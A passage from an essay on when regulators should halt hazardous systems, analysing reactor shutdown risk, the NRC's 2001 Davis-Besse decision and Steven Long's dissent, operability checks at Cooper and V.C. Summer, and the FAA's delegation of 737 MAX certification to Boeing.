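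The notice concerned pressurised-water reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox. In hot shutdown, these plants can still remove heat through the steam generators, with emergency feedwater and high-pressure injection available as backup. To reach cold shutdown, they must switch to a separate shutdown cooling system. Operators can make mistakes while starting it, and a wrongly set valve can drain coolant from the reactor.

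One of the old rules applied to a plant in hot shutdown that had lost both main cooling loops and one of its two decay-heat loops. The rule required the company to continue to cold shutdown, where the plant would rely on the remaining decay-heat loop and have few other ways to cool the fuel if that loop failed. If it stayed in hot shutdown, the plant could use the steam generators, because water would circulate to them without pumps.

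The NRC's draft therefore let these plants stop at hot shutdown within 12 hours for a range of faults, where the old rules had required cold shutdown within 36. The change was meant for short repairs, usually with only one train of equipment out, after which the reactor would return to power. Combustion Engineering plants got a similar option in 2005, but kept cold shutdown for two faults that removed a whole safety function. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009) describes a later correction. The NRC had found that a company might use the new option in reverse, entering hot shutdown during startup with equipment still broken and without the appropriate risk assessment, so the owners added a note to the rules to prevent this.

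Hot shutdown isn't always safer than cold shutdown. At Grand Gulf, with two service-water trains out, the core damage frequency was about twice as high in hot shutdown as in cold. The plant had another way to remove decay heat once it was cold, so the best course was to reach cold shutdown quickly. A rule that only requires a plant to stop leaves out the choice of shutdown state, which can matter as much as the decision to stop.

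### Costs outside the plant

The formula counts only damage to the reactor. A halt also takes away whatever the system was providing, and the harm depends on how easily people can replace it. Stopping a reactor may have little effect on the electricity supply on a mild night but could contribute to power cuts during a cold spell. *Modeling Robust Energy Systems Considering Weather Uncertainty and Nuclear Power Failures* (2025), a study of northern Europe, concludes that planners should include unplanned nuclear outages when judging an energy system's resilience, although it found the exact effect hard to estimate. If a railway stops, some passengers will drive instead, which is more dangerous.

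Planning reduces the harm from stopping. US rules allow operators an hour before they must begin an urgent shutdown, which gives them time to coordinate the loss of output with grid managers. A train company can arrange a replacement train, and the supplier of an AI model can warn the people who depend on it.

A regulator should assess harm to the public separately from the operator's lost income. In Generic Issue 59, the estimated safety benefit of running through a one-day repair was 0.17 person-rem per reactor-year, a tiny total radiation dose across everyone exposed. The estimated saving was $300,000 for each day of shutdown avoided, or $40 million if 134 plants each avoided one day. Companies therefore had a strong financial reason to want to keep running during repairs, even if doing so had no safety benefit.

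### How far the argument goes

A reactor that keeps running during a repair still faces the danger of a shutdown, because a disturbance elsewhere in the plant can force one at any moment, while the equipment is still broken and nobody is prepared. Mankamo and colleagues estimate that the chance of such a disturbance during an average repair is typically less than 1 per cent. That is a good reason to allow a short repair before a risky shutdown, but the chance grows with every day the repair takes.

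The comparison also relies on risk models that may be poor. *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA* (2020) argues that these models generally underestimate a reactor's risk. If a model makes both options look ten times safer than they are, the break-even time doesn't change, but both options may be unacceptable. Errors that affect one option more than the other can reverse the answer, as the rounding in Generic Issue 59 did. The Grand Gulf study may have favoured continuing because it left out fires and floods, which may matter more at power. It also left out some mistakes operators can make when rerouting cooling water during a shutdown, and that omission favoured stopping.

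A regulator can rely too heavily on a shutdown risk that nobody has calculated for the specific case. The NRC's *Technical Specification Improvement for Combustion Engineering Plants to Risk-Inform Requirements* (2006), a draft evaluation, proposed more time before shutdown when a plant had completely lost certain safety systems. Some of its reasoning was strong. It allowed 24 hours to restore one of the low-pressure injection pumps because the plant needs them for cooling after shutdown. It also acknowledged that the existing one-hour limit for a leaking containment building was not based on a specific risk assessment.

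The NRC's case for the high-pressure pumps was weaker. Four hours without them raised the chance of core damage by up to 1.7 in a million, against a guideline of 0.5 in a million. The NRC called this "close to" the guideline and added that avoiding a shutdown might offset the increase. That may well be true, but because the increase was more than three times the guideline, the NRC needed to estimate the risk avoided.

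Longer deadlines for worse faults can also give companies a reason to declare more equipment inoperable. If a plant gets three days to repair one train but a week to repair two, a company running late on the first repair can gain time by declaring a second train inoperable. Mankamo, Kim and Samanta warned about this in 1993 and advised always making the limit for several failures shorter than the limit for one.

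The case for continuing is much weaker where stopping removes most of the hazard. *Normative Engineering Risk Management Systems* (2013) analyzes a gas leak in a compressor module, where a more extensive shutdown lowers the chance of ignition but reduces production further. The operator is mainly trading output against safety. Keeping a train at a station when its warning system is broken also removes most of the hazard, since a train, unlike a reactor, has no decay heat to remove. An aircraft in flight is more like the reactor, because it has to keep flying until the crew can land it.

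## How much proof should a regulator need before ordering a halt?

Regulators can compare the risks of stopping and continuing only if somebody knows what is broken. Often the regulator only suspects a fault, and the operator insists that the plant is sound. In the autumn of 2001 the NRC suspected that Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, was leaking through cracks at the top of its reactor vessel. The agency drafted an order to shut the plant down for an inspection, then dropped it and let the reactor run 47 days past the date it had first set. When the owner, FirstEnergy, inspected the vessel, it found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel.

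### Six sister reactors

An 80-ton steel cap called the vessel head closes the top of the reactor vessel. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles passed through the head and carried the mechanisms that move the control rods. The head and nozzles are part of the pressure boundary, the metal shell that keeps hot, pressurised cooling water around the fuel.

Engineers had known since the 1980s that the nozzle alloy could crack. The cracks they had found in the control-rod nozzles of US reactors ran lengthwise, and such a nozzle may leak but is unlikely to snap. Early in 2001 the owner of Oconee Unit 3 in South Carolina found two nozzles with cracks running nearly halfway around. If such a crack grows far enough, the pressure in the vessel can eject the nozzle and leave a hole that drains the cooling water.

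In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting down, or to explain why they could safely wait. By November most of the results were in, and William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, included them in a draft shutdown order for Davis-Besse, which he sent to the agency's commissioners in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* (Travers, 2001). Davis-Besse was one of seven reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox. Inspections had found cracked and leaking nozzles at all of the other six, and three of those had cracks running around a nozzle.

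FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. It pointed to its camera inspections, but these had covered fewer nozzles each time: 65 of the 69 in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Deposits of boric acid, which plants dissolve in the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, hid the others. The company blamed the deposits on leaks from other parts. Four of the 69 nozzles had never been inspected.

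### Proof that only a shutdown could supply

Davis-Besse's licence already banned the condition that the NRC suspected. It allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, and a company that found such a leak had 36 hours to shut down. But the nozzles at Oconee 3 had leaked less than a gallon a year, far too little for a plant's instruments to detect. The separate limit for leaks of unknown origin was one gallon a minute, or more than 500,000 gallons a year. The required inspections could also miss the leaks, because nobody had to remove the insulation over the reactor head.

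The NRC nevertheless decided that it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown for breach of the licence. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, called this a Catch-22, because the agency could get that proof only after a shutdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that an agency with this standard would probably never order a shutdown. In its 28 years the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down once, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

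The indirect evidence was strong. Six out of six other reactors had leaks. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for small samples, adds one to the number of hits and two to the number of cases, which gives a 7 in 8 chance that Davis-Besse, the seventh reactor, was leaking too. Three of the six had cracks running around a nozzle, so the same rule gives an even chance that Davis-Besse did. The draft order called a leak at Davis-Besse "highly probable", and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely.

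But a leaking nozzle isn't necessarily about to break, and none of the inspections had found one that was. The NRC therefore had good evidence that Davis-Besse was breaching its licence but much weaker evidence that an accident was close.

The staff did not legally need direct proof to issue the order they had drafted. A company that receives an immediately effective order can ask to have it set aside on the ground that it rests on "mere suspicion" instead of "adequate evidence". Leaks at six sister plants and a record of partial inspections are more than mere suspicion. GAO recorded that nobody had raised a legal objection to the draft.

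The staff based the draft on a "potentially hazardous condition" so that they would not have to prove a leak. The NRC normally presumes that a plant is safe enough if it follows the regulations, but its staff can rebut that presumption if new information reveals a hazard the regulations don't address. In this case, the required inspections could not find the leaks.

### Four principles out of five

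The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant that might be unsafe despite following the rules. Staff borrowed five principles that the agency had written for another purpose, which was to judge companies' requests to change their licences. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one, and the draft order gave these reasons:

| Principle | Staff's finding |
|---|---|
| The plant meets current regulations | Met, because its inspections followed the rules |
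| It keeps enough layers of protection | Not met, because those inspections could miss flaws in one of the three barriers against a release of radiation |
| It keeps enough safety margin | Not met, because a nozzle might break before anyone noticed a leak |
| Any increase in core damage frequency is small | Not met, because the estimate was very uncertain and the true figure could be high |
| Monitoring can check the risk estimate | Not met, because nobody could verify FirstEnergy's assumptions without a proper inspection |

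By the end of November the staff also doubted that the plant met the first principle. The guidance did not specify what to do if a plant failed one principle or four, or whether any mattered more than the others.

Travers told the commissioners on 21 November that the staff intended to issue the order after five working days. The order would have required FirstEnergy to shut the reactor down by 31 December and keep it shut until the company had shown that the nozzles were free of significant defects. This would have moved the burden of proof to the company, the only party able to inspect the nozzles.

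### FirstEnergy's offer

The NRC then told FirstEnergy that the order was with the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. FirstEnergy made an offer the next day. In a second memorandum under the same title, Travers listed what it had promised:

- to shut down by 16 February 2002 instead of the end of March
- to inspect every nozzle during that shutdown
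- to lower the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605°F to 598°F
- to do as little maintenance and testing as possible on the main safety systems while the reactor ran
- to give operators more training and assign dedicated staff

Some of these compensatory measures were weak. An NRC official told GAO that lowering the temperature by seven degrees for seven weeks would hardly slow the cracks, and dismissed the measures as "window dressing". Staff did think one measure would reduce the risk significantly. FirstEnergy was to dedicate an operator to switching on emergency equipment by hand if a nozzle came out. The NRC counted this as a safety benefit without checking what the company meant by "dedicated", and learned after approving the delay that the operator would also have other regular duties.

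*Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003) describes a meeting at which NRC managers asked for a show of hands on whether to order Davis-Besse to shut down. Steven Long, a senior risk analyst at the agency, was one of three staff members who voted for the order. The technical reviewers favoured it, but the managers opposed it and outnumbered them. Everyone then agreed that the plant was unlikely to eject a nozzle before 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later described this as agreement that there was no significant safety concern. Long rightly rejected that description, because the probability of an accident can be low and still be unacceptable.

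The NRC accepted the offer on 4 December. It kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision and took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. The inspector general concluded that the agency had acted largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files to settle the matter.

### What the inspection found

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*, FirstEnergy reported three cracked nozzles to the NRC on 27 February. On 7 March it discovered a cavity where boric acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten through the reactor head's six inches of carbon steel. Over an area of about 16 square inches, only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick held in the cooling water. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had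 bulged and begun to crack.

In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Even if the reactor had run until FirstEnergy's original date, at the end of March, there would probably have been no accident. The company replaced the head and the plant's management, and the reactor stayed shut for two years at a cost of about $640 million.

The inspection found the cracks and leaks that the overruled staff had expected, but none of them had predicted the cavity. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argued that the inspection had vindicated the staff. However, the case for the order has to rest on what the staff knew in November 2001, which was a good reason to inspect.

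### The risk estimate

The NRC's staff had estimated the risk of waiting by multiplying two probabilities. They put the chance that a cracked nozzle would break and open a medium-sized hole at 0.02 per year, or 1 in 50. They used FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370, for the chance that such a hole would lead to core damage.

0.02 per year × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

The cracks therefore added 5.4 in 100,000 per year to the core damage frequency, roughly doubling the plant's normal figure. Under the guidance the staff had borrowed, the NRC generally refuses a licence change that adds more than 1 in 100,000 per year. It requires extra analysis for a change that adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

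Over the 47 days from 31 December to 16 February, that rate gives about 7 in a million. The NRC reported about 5. According to GAO, the staff had treated the period as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4, and had then lowered the result to 5 "to account for uncertainties". Uncertainty is a reason to give a range or err on the high side, not to lower the figure. The correction makes little difference to the comparison. Under another NRC guideline, for relaxing the technical specifications, anything above 0.5 in a million is unacceptable, and both figures are at least ten times that.

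In 2004 the NRC defended the estimate by averaging it over a year. With seven weeks of added risk and none for the rest of the year, the average came to 5 in a million per year, which was within the guideline. Three nuclear engineering professors hired by GAO to review the numbers compared this to excusing a driver who goes 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time and leaves the car in the garage for the rest, because the average speed is only 10. GAO found no sign that anyone at the NRC had done the calculation before February 2004.

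The agency's better argument was that it often tolerates a higher risk for a short time. A total risk of 7 in a million would fall within the limit that companies now use to calculate repair deadlines. But a 47-day delay would exceed the 30-day cap on those deadlines, and the cap is needed because risk models can be badly wrong, as the one for Davis-Besse was.

### What the estimate left out

The staff had considered only cracks that run around a nozzle and break it off, not corrosion of the head. According to GAO's consultants, they apparently believed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. Yet a 1987 industry study had found that concentrated boric acid could corrode up to four inches of steel a year, enough to get through a six-inch head in 18 months. In an internal 1994 memo, NRC staff had accepted that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but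 put the danger at least six to nine years away.

Signs had also appeared at the plant itself. Before 1998 workers had seldom needed to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned them 28 times. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged repeatedly and collected particles of rust. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head in 2000. The inspector couldn't recall them, but told GAO that they would not have seemed significant at the time. The NRC had rated the plant a good performer and was short of staff in the region, so nobody connected these signs.

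The estimate also had no margin of error. The consultants thought an honest margin would have been so wide that the figure would be of questionable value. One reason, according to Long, was that the risk assessment covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles, because FirstEnergy had argued that those near the centre of the head could not break off. The four left out included the nozzle that turned out to have a crack running round it and both of the nozzles with cavities beside them.

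The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery, about 110 times the 2001 figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one includes two faults that FirstEnergy found while the plant was shut. Debris could have clogged the sump that the emergency pumps draw water from late in an accident, and it could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. For the damaged head alone, the analysis gives a figure above 1 in 10,000, which is roughly twice the 2001 figure or more.

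In the later estimate, the analysts put the chance of a large break in the head over the year at 0.03, the chance that debris would then block the sump at 0.2, and the chance that operators could not recover from the blockage at 0.8. Multiplied together, these give 0.0048, which is most of the total of 0.006. The 2001 estimate had considered only a medium-sized break and had relied on FirstEnergy's figure for how well the emergency equipment would cope, but both the head and the emergency equipment were in worse condition than anyone had assumed.

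### Steven Long's dissent

In February 2003, Long wrote to the commissioners to object to how the agency had reached its decision, regardless of whether the decision was right. He had no general objection to risk estimates, which he had spent 16 years bringing into the NRC's work.

While the staff were drafting the order, they heard repeatedly that exceeding the risk guideline of 1 in 100,000 per year was not enough to justify a shutdown. They had to show either a breach of the rules or a failure of "adequate protection", the legal minimum for public safety. Managers decided that the staff could show neither, then used the same guideline to argue that the delay was acceptable. They were willing to rely on a low risk estimate to withhold the order, even though a high one would not have been enough to issue it.

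The low figure also depended on when the count began. The NRC counted 47 days from the start of January, but any cracks had been there long before. The agency had chosen 31 December largely for practical reasons, such as a shortage of inspection contractors, and had never shown that the risk up to then was acceptable. Long pointed out that 150 days had already passed since the request for inspections. At the NRC's rate, those days carried a risk of about 22 in a million, and all 197 days about 29 in a million. Even when spread over a year, as the NRC did in its defence, the 197-day risk is nearly three times the guideline.

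The guideline limits the total increase in risk, not just the latest part, so it is the wrong test for the next 47 days alone, even though only those days were still open to decision. A year has almost eight periods of 47 days. A regulator that restarts its count at each deadline could approve every period without the count ever exceeding the limit.

Long's second calculation covered the whole country. The NRC has never set a number for adequate protection, but it let plants run with core damage frequencies well above 1 in 10,000 per year, so he inferred that the limit must be higher. The United States had 69 pressurised-water reactors. If the core damage frequency at each rose by 1 in 10,000 per year, the national total would rise by 69 in 10,000. An ejected nozzle has a 27 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, so two ejections a year would add 54 in 10,000. By that standard, the public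 would still count as adequately protected if two reactors lost a nozzle every year.

The NRC's design rules, by contrast, require an "extremely low probability" that the pressure boundary will rupture. In its December 2002 explanation, the agency wrote that FirstEnergy had not needed to show strict conformance with that requirement. Long objected that the NRC had replaced a published rule with a looser one without telling anybody. The agency never stated the looser criterion, so Long had to infer it from what the agency tolerated. If he was wrong, the NRC could have corrected him only by naming the level of risk it would not accept.

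His last argument was that the NRC needs less proof to order an inspection than to cite a company for a violation. NRC managers held that a plant complies with its licence until somebody finds a leak there. Long accepted this for citations, since an accusation needs proof. But the purpose of an inspection order is only to get information, and he thought it absurd to require the NRC to have the information before it could ask for it. He argued that the agency could use its judgement when ordering an inspection and count the evidence from the six sister plants. He also found it ironic that managers refused to infer a leak at Davis-Besse from other reactors, yet relied on a risk estimate based on data from other reactors and laboratory tests.

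### The NRC's defence

The NRC's strongest argument was its projection of crack growth, from which it concluded that seven more weeks would make no appreciable difference. No one on the staff had told managers that a nozzle was likely to come out. When FirstEnergy inspected, the number of cracked nozzles and the extent of the cracking matched what the staff had expected. The NRC's judgement about the cracks held up, but it had not analysed the danger from corrosion at all.

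The NRC also told GAO that it has to rely heavily on information from companies, which the law requires to be complete and accurate. Some of the information FirstEnergy submitted may have been incomplete or inaccurate. But the agency already knew or could have asked for much of the missing information, and its staff had not independently reviewed the results of FirstEnergy's past inspections.

On the decision process, the NRC replied that its rules covered the vast majority of situations, and that in the rare case they didn't, its most senior managers should decide after hearing the experts. Long's division director called the process "a good and appropriate model for future actions". Leaving room for judgement is reasonable, because no rule could have listed this fault in advance. But managers still need to record their reasons, or nobody outside the agency can tell whether they weighed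 the evidence or preferred to wait.

GAO found that the process behind the NRC's decision lacked credibility, but it "did not necessarily question" the decision itself, given what the NRC knew and that no accident happened.

### Did later guidance fill the gap?

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, covering the process, the factors to consider, the weight of each factor and the quality of evidence required. The NRC replied that it already had enough guidance, but by September 2005 it had released *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision Making Process for Emergent Issues* (2005), an office procedure known as LIC-504.

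A later version, the NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020), cites GAO's recommendations and corrects some of the problems from 2001. Staff must first decide whether the problem calls for immediate action, and they have a month to document their reasons. They must tell the decision-makers about the main assumptions and uncertainties behind any estimate. The procedure also warns managers about common errors of judgement, such as favouring the status quo.

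It doesn't weight the factors, on the ground that they differ too much to combine formally. It also sets no standard of proof. If a plant follows the regulations, NRC staff still have to show that the regulations aren't enough. A future team that knew of leaks at six sister plants but had no direct evidence would have a better process for arguing its case, but no clearer idea of how much evidence it needed.

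Under LIC-504, a core damage frequency of around 1 in 1,000 per year suggests that the NRC should act at once. The 2001 estimate for Davis-Besse, with the plant's normal risk included, comes to roughly 1 in 10,000. But staff following the procedure are expected to use a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst that the evidence allows. If they had assumed that a nozzle would break within the year, the figure would have been 2.7 in 1,000, above that level. The outcome would have depended on whether managers used the best estimate or the worst plausible one, and people at the 2001 meeting were divided over much the same question.

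### Halting a plant to look inside

Long's distinction between an accusation and a request for information has an economic basis. A halt without an inspection protects the public only while it lasts, but a short halt for an inspection can protect them for much longer because it ends with either evidence that the plant is sound or a repair.

Suppose that a plant may have a hidden fault. If the fault exists, it brings a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion accident before the next planned inspection in two years' time, so the expected harm is $1 billion. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, Davis-Besse's owner spent about $550,000 a day on replacement electricity. At that price, the regulator's two options compare as follows:

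| Type of halt | Cost | Worth ordering if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for the full two years | $400 million | 40 per cent |
| Stop for two weeks and inspect | $8 million | 0.8 per cent |

The regulator needs about a fiftieth as much proof to order the inspection. This estimate assumes that the inspection would reliably find the fault and that the company could then repair it, and it leaves out the risk of the shutdown itself. If an inspection would probably be inconclusive, the regulator gains little by ordering one and so needs a stronger case.

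At Davis-Besse the benefit of an earlier halt was smaller, because the company was going to inspect in February anyway. Halting earlier would have removed only 47 days of risk. The NRC estimated the chance of an accident in that time at 7 in a million. If an accident would cost $100 billion, removing that risk was worth $700,000, much less than the $8 million cost of a two-week stop. So waiting was reasonable if the estimate was sound.

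The later analysis puts the risk far higher, at 6 in 1,000 per year, which comes to about 770 in a million over 47 days, or $77 million. That figure includes the risk from the faulty sump and pumps. A nozzle inspection would not have found those faults, but repairing the head would have prevented the breaks that made them so dangerous. In November 2001 nobody could have known which figure was closer to the truth, but even a 1 in 10 chance that the higher one was right would have made the inspection worth its cost. A 1 in 10 chance of a serious error was plausible, because the agency had known about cracks running round US nozzles for less than a year and its staff had called their own estimate highly uncertain.

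An unreliable estimate is therefore a reason to inspect sooner, but the NRC used one to justify waiting. Long warned at the time that the agency needed inspection results to build a trustworthy model, yet was using an untrustworthy one to make the inspections look less urgent.

The regulator can sometimes get evidence without halting the system. Before the vote, the NRC could have asked for the 2000 photographs of the head and had a corrosion specialist examine them. This would have taken very little effort, and rust on a carbon steel head would have been direct evidence from Davis-Besse itself. A regulator that has not yet asked for such records has an equally weak basis for ordering a halt and for concluding that one is unnecessary.

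Companies have some reason to fear that a short halt will become a long one. The draft order would have kept Davis-Besse shut until FirstEnergy satisfied the NRC, with no limit on how long the agency could take to decide. If a regulator halts a plant on modest evidence because it needs only two weeks to inspect it, the regulator should say in advance what it will look for and what result would let the plant restart. After a clean inspection, it would then need new evidence to keep the plant shut. FirstEnergy's inspection produced more than enough evidence to keep Davis-Besse shut, and the reactor did not restart until 2004.

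## How far can a regulator rely on the operator's own assessment?

When the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running in 2001, it relied on FirstEnergy's account of inspections that NRC staff had not independently reviewed. The agency could have checked more than it did, but no regulator can check everything. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a proposal from the NRC's executive director to its commissioners, puts routine inspection at 2,018 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, about what one full-time employee works. The owner of Palisades, a single-reactor plant in Michigan, told the newspaper The National that more than 1,000 people work there. By these figures, a plant's staff work roughly a thousand hours for every hour of routine inspection.

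The company knows its machines better than the regulator does, and US rules make it responsible for deciding whether its equipment works. If the NRC made those decisions, it would have to judge its own decisions after a failure, and companies would have less reason to look for faults.

### How a reactor company decides that equipment still works

The company makes the decision through an operability determination, a documented judgement of whether a degraded system can still do its job. Operators look for problems all the time, on their rounds and in instrument readings, alarms and scheduled tests. When they find one, a senior reactor operator on shift first decides whether it has a real effect on the equipment's safety function. If it doesn't, the equipment is still presumed to work, and the company can deal with the problem through its ordinary repair programme. According to the NRC's guidance,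 the company may not have written down its reasons for this first decision, so inspectors may have to ask for them.

If the problem has a real effect on the equipment, the company can no longer presume that the equipment works. The equipment isn't automatically inoperable, but to keep relying on it, the company needs evidence that gives "reasonable assurance" it would work in the accident it is designed for. That evidence can include an analysis, a full or partial test, experience with similar equipment, or engineering judgement.

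The guidance equates reasonable assurance with a high degree of confidence but does not quantify it, and equipment can remain operable even after it becomes more likely to fail. In the earlier two-pump example, suppose wear raises one pump's chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 6 in 100. A shift operator might well have a high degree of confidence in a pump that still starts 94 times out of 100, but the two pumps would be six times as likely to fail together as before.

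How far a regulator can rely on the operator's assessment depends largely on whether the evidence applies to the conditions of an accident. In *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)*, Lochbaum (2013) gives the example of a company that has missed a six-monthly test and can't do it while the reactor is running. If the equipment has always passed by a wide margin, the company has good grounds to continue. In his second example, the cooling for a diesel generator's room is impaired, and workers test it in January, when it is 18°F (−8°C) outside and the equipment in the room is switched off. If the room barely stays below its temperature limit, the test is no evidence that it would do so in July with the engine running.

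The guidance also lets a company treat the absence of symptoms as evidence that a suspected internal fault isn't there. That inference is sound only if the fault would have produced symptoms. Palo Verde's cracked rod produced no symptoms that routine monitoring could detect.

NRC inspectors review a sample of these decisions and are supposed to reach the same high degree of confidence independently. Suppose a diesel generator's bearing runs hot during a test and the senior operator accepts it because no alarm sounded. An inspector might find that the limit in the manufacturer's manual is lower than the alarm setting, or that the temperature has been rising slowly for months. Inspectors have overturned companies' assessments in this way. At Oconee, they found that the company was wrong about a fault on one reactor and that the same fault affected the other two. At Browns Ferry in Alabama,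 the company's assessment did not cover every situation, and the inspectors' work led other plants to remove the same defective part.

Those reviews worked because the company had already noticed a problem and written down an answer. An inspector has much less to examine when the company sincerely believes nothing is wrong.

### Cooper, 2017

On 20 October 2016, operators at Cooper, a one-reactor plant in Nebraska, declared a cooling loop operable when it wasn't. The loop was part of the residual heat removal system, which can cool both the reactor core and the containment building. Lochbaum (2017), in *Cooper*, traces the mistake to maintenance during a refuelling shutdown. Workers had closed two hand-operated valves on lines that keep enough water flowing through the loop's two pumps to stop them overheating.

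After the maintenance, workers were supposed to reopen the valves and chain them open. Instead, they chained them shut and recorded them as open. A second operator checked the work and missed the error. In late November, staff who audited every locked valve in the plant missed it too. The next quarterly audit found it on 5 February 2017. By then the reactor had been supplying the grid for 89 days, although its licence allowed it to run for only 7 days with one loop out of service.

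The checks were less independent than they looked. The audit procedure didn't make clear that staff had to confirm the valve's position as well as the lock, so someone who saw a padlock in the expected place could mark the check as complete. Different staff could make the same mistake for the same reason, which is a kind of common-cause failure.

Equipment tests didn't expose the fault either. The loop's pumps ran 15 times in those 89 days, but never for longer than 2 minutes 18 seconds without enough flow. After a small or medium-sized pipe break, the pressure in the reactor would at first have been too high for these pumps to push water in. They would have kept running with almost no flow and could have overheated after about an hour. The other loop could have done the job alone, unless another failure, such as that of a diesel generator, had disabled it too.

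Once the company knew about the valves, it had to show that the pumps were undamaged. It compared their pressures and vibration with records from the previous two years and found no change. Its engineers calculated that a pump could run at low flow for 32 minutes before being damaged, and a consultant estimated an hour. Together, the pumps had run at low flow for less than 22 minutes. The NRC sent a special inspection team and issued two green findings, its mildest rating. Lochbaum, who often thought the NRC too lenient, agreed with the rating.

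The company was wrong in October, when its assessment rested on a signed form, but almost certainly right in February, when it relied on recorded measurements and two calculations that agreed.

### V.C. Summer and the six-hour generator

In 2023 the NRC and Dominion Energy disagreed about how well a damaged emergency diesel generator could still work at Dominion's V.C. Summer nuclear plant in South Carolina. The generator's fuel line had leaked in November 2022. According to ABC News' *South Carolina nuclear plant's cracked pipes get downgraded warning from nuclear officials*, the plant had found cracks and leaks at least five times over two decades. In October 2023 the NRC proposed a yellow rating, the second most serious of its four ratings (green, white, yellow and red). Dominion then showed that the generator could still have run for six hours in an emergency, and the NRC lowered the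 final rating to white.

Six hours are useful because crews often restore grid power within that time. Dominion also said the 2022 leak was the first in 40 years to disable an emergency generator, and it promised more resilient piping. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the owner's revisions "pencil-sharpening exercises that make a bad situation look better on paper". He thought the problem had lasted long enough to warrant the more serious rating.

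Dominion's evidence concerns how dangerous the last leak was. A six-hour run does not address Lyman's complaint that the company had repeatedly met the same fault without fixing it. The NRC's regional head partly agreed with him, and said the finding underlined the plant's need to get better at correcting its problems.

A regulator should also expect this kind of evidence to favor milder ratings, because an owner will contest a rating that is too severe but has no reason to contest one that is too mild. If the NRC's first ratings err equally often in both directions, appeals will mainly correct those that are too severe, and the final ratings will be too mild on average. The agency can offset this only by looking just as hard for evidence that a rating should be more severe.

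### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators go further and let manufacturers do part of the regulator's job. Under the FAA's delegation programme, Boeing employees known as authorised representatives can approve designs and test results on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the programme at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

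The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, and MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots corrected it. Boeing first designed the software for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far.

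Investigators for the US House transportation committee later found that little of this reached the FAA in a usable form. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed.

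Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. When the company settled a criminal charge in 2021, it admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency's training specialists about a change that let the software operate at low speeds. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

Boeing also didn't promptly tell the FAA about a fault in an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The approved design included the alert on every MAX, but a software error tied it to an optional display that most airlines hadn't bought, so the alert didn't work on about four-fifths of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, a few months after the first deliveries. It decided that safety didn't depend on the alert, postponed the fix to a software update planned for 2020, and kept delivering aircraft. It told the FAA only in November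 2018, after the first crash.

That crash was Lion Air Flight 610, which went into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. One of its sensors was reading about 21 degrees too high. When the FAA learned of the missing alert, it rated the risk as low, as Boeing had. But Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing cause of the crash. The aircraft had flown with the same fault the evening before. Because no alert appeared, that crew couldn't report one, and the mechanics had nothing to direct them to the bad sensor. Even if pilots don't need an alert to fly the aircraft, the people who decide whether it is fit to fly again may badly need it.

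### Flying on after the first crash

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a tail that moves by itself. In the final steps, pilots switch off the tail's electric motor and move the tail by hand. The FAA let the MAX keep flying and accepted Boeing's plan to have corrected software in the whole fleet by the middle of 2019.

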